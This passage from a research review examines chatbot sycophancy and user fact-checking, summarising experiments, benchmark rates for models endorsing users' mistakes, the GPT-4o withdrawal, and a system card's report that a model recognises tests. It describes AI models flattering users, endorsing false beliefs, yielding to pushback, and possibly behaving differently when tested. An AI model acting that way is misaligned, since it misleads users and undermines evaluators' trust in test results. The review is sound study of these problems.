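The unfamiliar questions might also explain a mismatch between what participants said and did. Afterwards, 115 of them described checking only under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people opened non-AI pages for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 opened them for all six questions or for none. They may have described themselves inaccurately, or some may look up whatever they don't know, which could have given them a reason to check all six answers.

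The finding that wrong answers made no difference to whether people checked is also imprecise, because people who check everything or nothing reveal little about what prompts a check. The results are compatible with the odds of checking being anywhere from 37% lower to 67% higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to open other pages. Participants rated their trust after finishing the questions, though Yazan and colleagues treat it as an attitude people already had when they started. By the time they gave this rating, those who had looked everything up had probably seen that the chatbot was often wrong. Low trust may therefore have been a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

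It is also unclear why participants more often opened a page for questions they considered hard for the chatbot. They may have checked because they doubted the answer, which would fit selective checking, or they may have called a question hard because they had found a source that contradicted the chatbot.

### Familiar topics and friendly chatbots

When the chatbot was wrong, people who were more familiar with the topic did worse. Each additional standard deviation of familiarity was associated with about 36% lower odds of answering correctly and about 52% higher odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer.

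False confirmation could explain this. Yazan and colleagues took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading web search results. Someone who had read a little about mirrors and animals might well remember the elephants, and the chatbot would then seem to confirm that memory. But participants rated their familiarity with the topic after seeing the chatbot's answer, and a plausible answer might have made the topic feel more familiar than it was.

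Some participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who used the neutral version. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance, though Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers. Warmth may make people more inclined to agree with a chatbot whether or not it is right. Warmth had no detectable effect on how often participants checked the answers, so people can rely more on a chatbot without checking it less.

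### Checks that didn't help

Participants who opened more ordinary web pages weren't more accurate. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and they suspect that many participants stopped looking as soon as one source matched the chatbot's answer. They cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

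People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall. But they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason.

In the yes-or-no model, a check always finds the truth. If many checks fail, users lose less when the chatbot's agreement stops them from checking, and it matters more whether the chatbot itself corrects them.

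Just having a chatbot available may also reduce checking. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which people answering medical questions looked for outside confirmation less often when they had access to an AI.

### Records of real conversations

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an AI classifier to study how people behave outside experiments, in 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in January 2026. Users checked facts or claims in 8.7% of these conversations, questioned reasoning that didn't hold up in 15.8% and pointed out possible missing context in 20.3%.

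These figures don't measure how often people check. The records leave out anything a user looked up in another tab, and some of the fact-checking they include may only be users asking Claude to confirm its own answer. The rate of questioning also depends on how often Claude's reasoning fails, since users have less to question when it is sound.

Users fact-checked in 5.5% of conversations that produced a document, program or other finished work, compared with 9.2% of the rest. Anthropic suggests that polished work may not seem to need checking, although users may also have tested it elsewhere. The first explanation could apply to someone who asks for two sentences about the 3% to send to a manager.

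Some users argue with the chatbot instead of opening a source. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 to study how people ask for personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Kerns reports in *Selling Sycophancy* that users pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations, compared with 15% normally, and that pushing back tended to make Claude more sycophantic. If the same happens with factual questions, a user who disputes the correct definition of a p-value might talk the chatbot into agreeing with the mistaken 3% figure, and would then have the error confirmed without having checked it.

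Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs. Their mildest category includes leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected, so the p-value conversation would probably belong there. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 60 conversations fell into this category. About 1 in 245 fell into a moderate category, which includes validating questionable beliefs, and about 1 in 1,300 fell into a severe one, which includes confirming delusions.

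The 1 in 60 figure isn't the rate at which Claude endorses mistakes, because users presumably don't express a mistaken belief in most conversations. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, for instance. The figure may also be inaccurate. Over 95% of the AI classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a classifier that always confused "none" with "mild" could still meet that standard. And if the classifier made the same mistake about p-values, it wouldn't flag Claude's endorsement of it.

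Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations in the moderate and severe categories. Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. Most users built on the validated belief, and few checked whether it was true.

This is what one would expect if agreement removes the reason to check. But the classifier selected these conversations because something had gone wrong in them, so they may leave out users who tested their beliefs early and avoided the problem. Showing that Claude's agreement made the difference would require comparing these users with similar people whom Claude had contradicted.

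Users gave fewer positive ratings than average to conversations in which they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted. But users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still tended to rate the conversation favourably. Presumably most of them hadn't discovered the mistake.

### One habit among several

Each method misses something that a direct test of selective checking would need.

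| | Checks made outside the chat | What the user expected | Decisions not to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | As people remember them | As people remember it | Only those people remember |
| Observation | Yes | If people mention it | Mostly missed |
| Page logs | Yes | No | Yes, but not the reason |
| Conversation records | No | If the user states it | No |

None of these studies of chatbot users had both a page log and a record of each person's first judgement, which together would fill most of these gaps.

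So far, selective checking seems to be one of several habits. Many people say they check an answer when it seems wrong, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw a few of them do it. Others check nearly everything or nearly nothing. People who check selectively also consider the stakes and the effort of checking.

A chatbot's agreement can reduce checking only among people who would otherwise check some of its answers but not all. If 100 people behaved like the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, about 27 would be in this group. About 41 would look up every answer even if the chatbot agreed with them. The other 32 or so would look up nothing, so they would have no checks to lose, though agreement could still deprive them of a correction. The group of 27 may well be larger in everyday use, where people have more opinions of their own for a chatbot to contradict and no search button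 beside every answer.

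## Tests of how often models endorse a user's mistake

A chatbot's agreement can harm a user who checks selectively only if the chatbot sometimes agrees with mistakes. Researchers measure how often it does by writing messages that contain mistakes and grading the replies.

### How a test works

The basic test extends the p-value comparison that illustrated independence to hundreds of questions. Researchers ask a model each question neutrally, ask it again with a user's mistaken belief included, and count how many answers change.

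The measured rate depends heavily on which questions are included and what counts as a failure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are reordered. This removes most lucky guesses and most misconceptions that the model shares with the user. It then counts a question as a failure if at least one wrong opinion changes the answer. If each of three wrong opinions independently had a 20% chance of doing so, the score would be 49%, although a user with one particular wrong belief would face a risk of only 20%.

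*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it moves away from the truth and towards the user's belief. Without that rule, a model that was confused by the longer prompt and gave an unrelated wrong answer would count as sycophantic, even though it had contradicted the user and so given them a reason to check. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets models answer "Uncertain" as well as yes or no, so it can distinguish models that adopt the user's mistake from models that only switch from the right answer to "Uncertain".

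### Stated beliefs, pushback and buried premises

A user can introduce a mistake in three ways. They can state a wrong belief along with the question, dispute the model's correct answer, or make a request that assumes the mistaken belief is true, such as asking how to explain the 3% chance to a manager.

Stated beliefs and buried premises are the most important cases for studying how agreement reduces checking. A user who pushes back has already read an answer that conflicts with their belief, which gives them a reason to check that the p-value user never gets. If the model then backs down, it may remove that reason, but the user still knows that the belief was disputed.

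Pushback scores are also a poor substitute for scores on the other kinds of test. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found that models gave in to false medical claims in 7.0% of trials when the user raised the claim as a challenge, and in 2.5% when the claim came with the question. An earlier test, SycEval, found the opposite order. Anthropic tests for false premises separately from factual questions in at least one of its system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's behavior.

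### The early evidence and the GPT-4o episode

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in three ways. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The third test put the mistake in the premise of a request, with the user asking for an analysis of a famous poem but crediting it to the wrong poet. The assistants frequently wrote the analysis without correcting the user, even though they could all name the right poet when asked.

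Sharma and colleagues then examined whether preference training, which adjusts a model towards the replies that people prefer, was a cause. They described 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each reply was, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though people also tended to prefer more truthful replies.

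In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared convincing replies that endorsed a misconception with replies that corrected it. They scored the replies with the preference model used to train Claude 2, a program that stands in for human raters. It scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the most difficult misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, but they weren't allowed to use the internet, so they had to judge the replies without checking, much like the boss in Prendergast's model.

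The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Critics condemned the model for mirroring users' sentiments even when those sentiments were inaccurate or potentially harmful (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *When Truth Is Overridden*). OpenAI later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

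Most sycophancy may start before preference training, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, developers train a model to predict text and then to imitate example replies. After that second stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of about 4 percentage points in those four. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

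The three models are small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots that learn from the ratings of millions of users. The GPT-4o episode suggests that a late change can still make a model much worse. But a developer who fixed only the ratings would probably leave a lot of sycophancy in place.

### Three measurements from 2025

Wang and colleagues reported the highest of the well-known rates. They gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions with four options and told them that the user believed a randomly chosen wrong option was correct. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert made little difference. Models agreed less often when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else ("they believe") than to the user ("I believe").

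All seven were small models with about 7 billion parameters, and they had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to work through the question. Some, such as Pythia and OPT, score little better than guessing on exams like this, so copying the user's letter is not such a bad strategy for them, and it doesn't show that they abandoned a right answer. The 63.7% figure includes endorsements from all causes.

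SycEval, by Fanous and colleagues, tested three commercial models mainly on pushback. As *FIGS* (2026) describes it, a challenger disputes the model's answer to a mathematical or medical question with increasing force, starting with a plain contradiction and adding a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. SycEval counts any change between right and wrong, in either direction, as sycophantic, and its results are usually summarized as sycophancy in 58.2% of cases. Batista and Griffiths report that models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases. In the other 43.5%, about three-quarters of the changes, a wrong answer became right. The models may have given way for no good reason in some of those cases, but they didn't endorse a mistake.

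In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested how often models accept a false claim built into a math problem. They took 504 problems from recent mathematics competitions, altered each one so that it stated something false but plausible, and asked models to prove it. For example, a problem that had asked for a number might now ask the model to show that the answer is 40. GPT-5 did best, producing a supposed proof of the false statement 29.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time.

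Some of this agreement comes from inability rather than deference. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it had failed to solve the original problem and 21.5% when it had solved it. A model that can't do the mathematics may not notice the error. Models have become much better at mathematics since, so these rates have probably fallen, although the 21.5% shows that a model can solve a problem and still accept a false version of it.

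### Where rates stand in late 2026

Newer papers report anything from under 1% to over 90%, mostly because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues put the same small model, SmolLM3, through three tests. It gave up correct answers under pressure at a rate of 43%, showed social sycophancy, such as excessive validation, at a rate of 75%, and agreed with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research 92% of the time. The last figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Those questions have two options and no right answer, so a model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time. (On one of these opinion tests, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users 72% of the time, according to Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*.)

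Ping and colleagues give the best recent estimate of how often models endorse factual mistakes. They ran 1.2 million trials on 500 medical questions with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each question they wrote a plausible false claim, which a doctor verified. In half the trials, the prompt also contained the verified answer. Without that answer, the models endorsed a false claim that came with the question 3.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.2% for a version of Qwen3 to 7.4% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

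That is far below Wang and colleagues' 63.7%. The models were larger and could explain their answers in full sentences, and most of them probably knew more about the questions. All five came out in 2025 or earlier, so they aren't the newest models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. According to the same card, Sonnet 5 mentions much more often than earlier models did that it may be in a test, and its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on behavior. Still, a model that can recognise a test might reject a misconception planted in the test but agree with the same one from a real user.

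Ping and colleagues also found that endorsement depended more on the question than on the model. When the claim came with the question, the odds of endorsement were about 67 times as high for a question on which models readily endorsed the claim as for an average question. They were only about 3 times as high for a model that readily endorsed claims as for an average model. A low average rate can therefore hide particular misconceptions that models endorse quite often.

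Models may be especially likely to endorse the mistakes people actually make. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a note to each problem giving the user's "take", with a wrong answer and a reason for it. Two ways of writing the reason reduced models' performance by 11% and 7%. When the note instead used a wrong answer that a fairly strong model had actually given, performance fell by 34%. Real mistakes usually have some plausible reasoning behind them, as with the 3% reading of a p-value, which has misled many intelligent people.

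### Why a low rate isn't enough

A model that told every user they were wrong would endorse no mistakes, so it would get a perfect score on any test that includes only mistaken users. It would be useless to someone who checks only the answers the model disputes. If that person were right 80% of the time, they would have to check every answer, and 80 of every 100 checks would find no mistake.

The same trade-off exists between less extreme models. Suppose one model agrees with 95% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong, and another agrees with 60% and 10%. A test with only mistaken users would rank the second model higher. With that model, the user in the example would miss 2 mistakes per 100 questions instead of 4, but would have to check 50 answers instead of 20.

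A better test also includes users who are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests models on greatest common divisor problems, such as finding the largest number that divides both 48 and 18. It reports separate results for problems where the user gives no answer, a correct answer or a wrong answer. The study's training examples contained only users with correct answers, which the model confirmed, and a model trained on such examples learns to confirm wrong answers too. That model would score very well when users are right, so only the problems with wrong answers would expose the fault.

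Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports less sycophancy but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. This concerns tone more than facts, but it suggests that a developer who tries to make a model less agreeable can overcorrect.

### Yielding or reasonable updating

Changing an answer can also be reasonable, as it was for the chatbot with an expert user in the formal model. Whether it is depends on the model's initial confidence. Suppose users who state a belief about a yes-or-no question are right 70% of the time. If the user disagrees, a model that was 90% confident in its answer should keep it, with its confidence reduced to about 79%. A model that was 65% confident should drop to about 44% and switch. A test that only counts changed answers would score this justified switch as sycophancy.

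Atwell and colleagues developed a method called BASIL to tell these cases apart. It compares how far a model shifts its belief with how far a rational Bayesian would. According to Batista and Griffiths, Atwell and colleagues found that models shift too far towards the user's view. So reasonable updating doesn't explain all of the sycophancy that simpler tests detect.

Other experiments reach the same conclusion by holding the evidence fixed. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up than when the models judged both arguments side by side. Presenting an argument as a follow-up doesn't make it stronger, so it shouldn't make a model more likely to endorse it.

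Ping and colleagues found that when users challenged a correct medical answer, models gave in 8.7% of the time to a bare assertion but only 5.7% of the time to one backed by several invented sources. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the sources and treated them as suspect. That is sensible, but it means that challenges with no evidence at all worked more often. Models also gave in more often to users who claimed to be physicians, which is at least partly reasonable. They gave in to medical students much more than to nurses, which is harder to defend.

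None of this justifies endorsing the 3% reading. The definition of a p-value is settled, so a user's unsupported belief should barely change the answer of a model that gives the right definition when asked neutrally.

### What the rates mean for a selective checker

In the yes-or-no model, s was the probability that a chatbot agrees with the user when its neutral answer differs from theirs. A test estimates s for mistaken users fairly directly if it keeps only questions the chatbot gets right when asked neutrally and tries one wrong belief per question. Wang and colleagues' rate is higher than s because it includes mistakes the models would have made anyway. If a model got half of the four-option questions right and spread its errors evenly, it would pick the user's wrong letter 17% of the time without being told the user's answer. An agreement rate of 63.7% would then correspond to an s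 of about 56%.

Whether a user should check depends on the total rate at which the chatbot endorses mistakes, regardless of the cause. For the user who is right 80% of the time, a check takes two minutes and an uncaught mistake wastes an hour. If the chatbot agrees with 95% of users who are right, skipping the check after agreement saves this user time on average as long as the chatbot endorses less than about 13% of the user's mistakes.

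| | Mistakes endorsed | Chance the user is wrong, given agreement | Average loss from skipping a two-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claims, five open-weight models (Ping and colleagues) | 3.7% | 1% | 0.6 minutes |
| False theorems, GPT-5 (Petrov and colleagues) | 29.0% | 7% | 4.3 minutes |
| Exam questions, seven small models (Wang and colleagues) | 63.7% | 14% | 8.6 minutes |

At the medical rate, a user can reasonably check answers selectively, but at either of the other two rates the user should check every answer. The same person could face either situation with the same chatbot, depending on the question, and the answers would look much alike. The tests also used preselected mistakes, whereas a user's mistakes probably cluster around popular misconceptions, which models may endorse more often.

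### Whether the reply gives a reason to check

All of these tests grade the model's answer, but none measures whether the reply leaves a mistaken user with a reason to check. A reply can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

Petrov and colleagues sort replies to false theorems into four groups. In one, "Corrected", the model works out what the theorem should have been and proves that, without disproving the false version. They count this as non-sycophantic, though they say correcting the user openly would be better. When they told models to check each problem before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 34.1%, and the gains came mainly from models that fixed the problem without pointing out the mistake. If a chatbot did this for the p-value user, it would write two accurate sentences for the manager and never mention the 3%. The report might be correct, but a user who skimmed the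 reply would keep the mistaken belief and have no reason to check it.

A model can also give a correct answer with so much reassurance that the user barely notices the correction. *FIGS* points out that SycEval grades only correctness, so it passes a right answer with unwarranted praise or biased scrutiny of the user's premises. Switching from a correct answer to "Uncertain" is another borderline case, because it might prompt the user to check when a confident "yes" would not.

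Conversely, a reply that would fail most tests might still lead the user to the right definition. For example, it could accept the 3% reading but add that statisticians often warn against it and link to the American Statistical Association's statement.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, criticize most research on sycophancy for treating it as a fixed output instead of a process between a person and a machine. That criticism is fair when it comes to whether users skip their own checks. A grader can decide whether a reply contains the right definition, but only an experiment with people who believe the 3% reading and have a source within reach can show whether they open it.

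## Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Several research teams have run experiments comparing the effects of agreeable and less agreeable chatbots on people who talk to them. None seems to have recorded whether people opened a source after the chatbot endorsed a mistake. The experiments do show how agreement affects people's beliefs, confidence, work and trust, and in one of them participants could test the chatbot's advice.

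### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths adapted Wason's number task for a chatbot conversation. Each of their 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The chatbot then offered another set of numbers that fitted the actual rule (all three numbers had to be even), and the participant guessed again, for three rounds in all.

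The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its examples. If someone guessed "increases by 2", it might offer 8, 10, 12 to fit the guess, or 2, 8, 14 to contradict it. One group saw random even numbers whatever they guessed, and another saw examples from GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which ones to choose.

| The chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
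| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ordinary chatbot's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Neither chatbot had to give a false example, because 8, 10, 12 fits the rule. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% found the rule, so praise doesn't seem to be the reason people did badly.

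The gap between random examples and the ordinary chatbot is large and clear. The evidence for the other gaps is weaker. The difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could easily be due to chance, and the difference between 14.1% and 5.9% was significant only in a one-sided test.

Random examples helped more than contradictions, probably because a contradiction can remove one wrong idea and leave another in place. Someone who sees 2, 8, 14 has to give up "increases by 2" but can still believe that the numbers must rise in equal steps. A random set such as 16, 4, 10 rules out both ideas.

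The agreeable chatbots mostly left people as sure as they had been at the start. Batista and Griffiths write of AI "manufacturing certainty", but confidence rose by only 5 or 10 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who saw random examples, confidence fell by 57 points on average, although about 70% of the group still hadn't found the rule. Many of these people were wrong but had come to doubt their answer, and outside the laboratory that doubt would be a reason to look something up.

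About 16% of the people who saw random examples dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. The people who dropped out may have been the most confused. But even if the same 16% gave no final rule and would all have failed to find the correct one, the discovery rate with random examples would still be about 25%, four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot.

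The experiment shows that people miss counter-evidence when a chatbot doesn't supply it. Because participants had no outside source to consult and couldn't test their own sets of numbers, as Wason's participants could, the experiment can't show that agreement made anyone abandon a check.

### Novices and a chatbot that never corrects them

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues came closest to testing the whole claim in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025). They asked 24 undergraduates who knew some machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. One program predicted whether people had high incomes, and the other predicted whether wines were of high quality. One of the errors was that the income data had ten low earners for every high earner, so the program could look accurate while missing most of the high earners.

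Each student repaired one program with an agreeable chatbot and the other with a corrective one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, read each message from the student and gave the chatbot a list of the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. The agreeable chatbot had instructions to affirm those beliefs even if they were flawed, and never to hint at a better answer. The corrective chatbot had no instructions about agreement, but it tended to correct the misconceptions once it had the list.

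Before using a chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They also rated 12 statements about it from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes and rated the statements again. This gave the researchers a record of each student's first judgement, which the studies of everyday checking lacked.

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% was not distinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied a lot, but the difference between the chatbots was clear.

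The students' beliefs followed a similar pattern. The corrective chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, and the agreeable one left them roughly where they were. Neither had a significant effect on beliefs that were already right. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but they found no significant change in students' confidence in their wrong beliefs after the agreeable chatbot, so "preserve" would be a better word. Agreement also kept people wrong in the number task without making them much surer.

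The corrective chatbot's advantage was mainly in how strongly students held their beliefs. There was no detectable difference in the number of statements they got right, so a typical student may have gone from firmly believing something false to doubting it. Such a student would not have learned the answer, but if they check only the beliefs they doubt, they would now have a reason to check this one.

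The chatbot's agreement seemed to reduce accuracy less among students who often used chatbots. If the researchers coded chatbot use in the standard way, agreement lowered accuracy by about 22 points on the 200-point scale for infrequent users and by only about 4 points for frequent users. These estimates are very rough because they come from 24 students.

### Following good and bad advice alike

Bo and colleagues also used each student's messages and code changes to classify each stretch of work. They counted a stretch as overreliance if the student made a mistaken change because the chatbot recommended it. With the agreeable chatbot, students spent significantly more of their time overrelying on its recommendations.

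The other measures don't suggest that agreement made the students less careful. The students put misconceptions into their messages about equally often with both chatbots, and followed the advice about equally often, but the agreeable chatbot's advice was worse. Suppose a student follows 70% of each chatbot's suggestions, whether good or bad, and that 60% of the agreeable chatbot's suggestions are bad compared with 10% of the corrective one's. The student will follow bad advice in 42% of cases with the agreeable chatbot and 7% with the corrective one.

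Students didn't become more careful when the advice got worse. They may question things only when they meet a contradiction, but the result would be the same if they never questioned a chatbot.

Unlike participants in the number task, the students could check for themselves by running the program after each change and reading its scores, which don't depend on what the chatbot says. Bo and colleagues don't report whether students did this less often with the agreeable chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreement reduced checking.

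The scores may not have helped much anyway. The researchers deliberately didn't tell students which score mattered, and a student who looked only at overall accuracy could have thought the income program was working well. Students also couldn't tell from a score what was wrong. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a misconception, received irrelevant code and spent several turns trying to get it to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. The student could see the code failing, but blamed the code and didn't question the idea behind it.

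Another student's behaviour counts against the claim that contradiction prompts checking. This student thought the income program couldn't be overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to work well on new ones) because it used only six features. The corrective chatbot said directly that this was wrong. The student could have checked by trying the suggested fix and looking at the scores, but dismissed the fix, kept the mistaken belief, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

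The experiment compared agreement with correction and had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the students would have done better on their own. The corrective chatbot also had unusually good information, because another model with access to the solutions had identified each student's misunderstandings for it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy. They also encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses, because the two chatbots had behaved much alike in pilot tests when people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code.

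### Most students didn't notice

Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed. When the researchers asked them afterwards, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference. Five mentioned things like formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described anything related to agreement. On average, the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

Participants rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, felt more engaged when using it, and thought the program had improved more. But some attributed the difference to themselves. One student believed the session with the agreeable chatbot had gone worse because of their own uninformed questions.

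Half the students said they had seen chatbots in everyday use give inconsistent answers in order to keep agreeing with them. Most still missed this tendency when it affected their own work. One of them pointed out that wrong information is easy to spot only "if you are well-versed in the field".

Another student expected that "if I'm wrong", a chatbot "should correct me". A selective checker also assumes that they haven't made a mistake if the chatbot doesn't correct them. This assumption was false for the agreeable chatbot, and the student was among those who over-relied on it. The p-value user makes the same assumption, but has no failing program to suggest that something is wrong.

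### Compared with having no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann gave each participant ten decisions from a list of 30, which ranged from stock-market forecasts to giving money away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without any chat.

The ordinary chatbot favoured arguments for people's first leanings, but it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a right answer, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations and their confidence rose by 0.14.

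The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, compared with 29 points for the ordinary chatbot. The extra sycophancy made participants' choices converge less, but those choices still didn't end up detectably further apart than the choices of people who had no chatbot.

These results are evidence against the idea that people generally do better by not asking an agreeable chatbot. They are weaker evidence about someone with a specific misconception, because the averages include everyone whose first leaning was sensible. A chatbot that helps most people could still leave that person worse off. The experiment mainly measured decisions and confidence, which don't show whether anyone checked what the chatbot said.

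### Opinions and emails

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version had no special instructions. They ran all four through standard tests and then used them in experiments with people. The first three rows of the table come from the tests and the rest from the experiments.

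| | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after repeated pressure from the user | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Correct on general knowledge, with no user opinion | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Discussions in which people changed their opinion | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions in which people lost confidence | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
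| Average gain in email quality, on a scale of 0 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

In the first experiment, 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the chatbot. The versions differed widely in how firmly they kept their positions under pressure, but people changed their opinions at similar rates with each one. Average confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions.

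People were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective version than after talking to the ordinary one. Of the experiment's results, this loss of confidence comes closest to a reason to check. However, the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

In the second experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, got feedback from one version of the chatbot and revised their drafts. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 to 9 for those who used the others. The quality of the final emails, as graded by another AI model, didn't differ between the groups.

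The tasks were very different from the students', which may explain why the results seem to clash. The question of a four-day week has no right answer, and most adults can already write a complaint about noisy neighbours, so people had little opportunity to make a mistake that a chatbot could endorse. Naveed and Fain also reported no measure of checking.

Their clearest result was that people rated the objective version lower in the policy discussions. Participants gave it about 0.7 to 0.8 points less for respect, on a five-point scale, than the other versions. They were also less satisfied with it, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, so people showed no clear preference for more agreement than a chatbot usually gives. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to disagree,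 and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which of the two people disliked.

### Political views and personal disputes

In other experiments, agreement did make people surer. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots across three experiments. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less extreme and less certain. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* notes that some participants talked to a chatbot without special instructions, which, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, had no effect on attitudes.

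Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy and found that one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This fits the number task, where biased examples did more harm than praise did. A chatbot that stopped complimenting its users but still gave them only facts that support their views would probably leave them just as certain.

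Participants in these experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This could reduce checking in both cases, because users may take agreement from a seemingly impartial source as a real second opinion and dismiss disagreement from a seemingly biased one without looking anything up. The main results concern attitudes, certainty and enjoyment, so they can't show whether either effect occurred.

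*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on personal disputes. In two of them, people imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

People who received agreeable replies rated themselves as more in the right than those who received critical ones, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, though the difference was only half a point in the real disputes. When people wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who got agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got critical ones.

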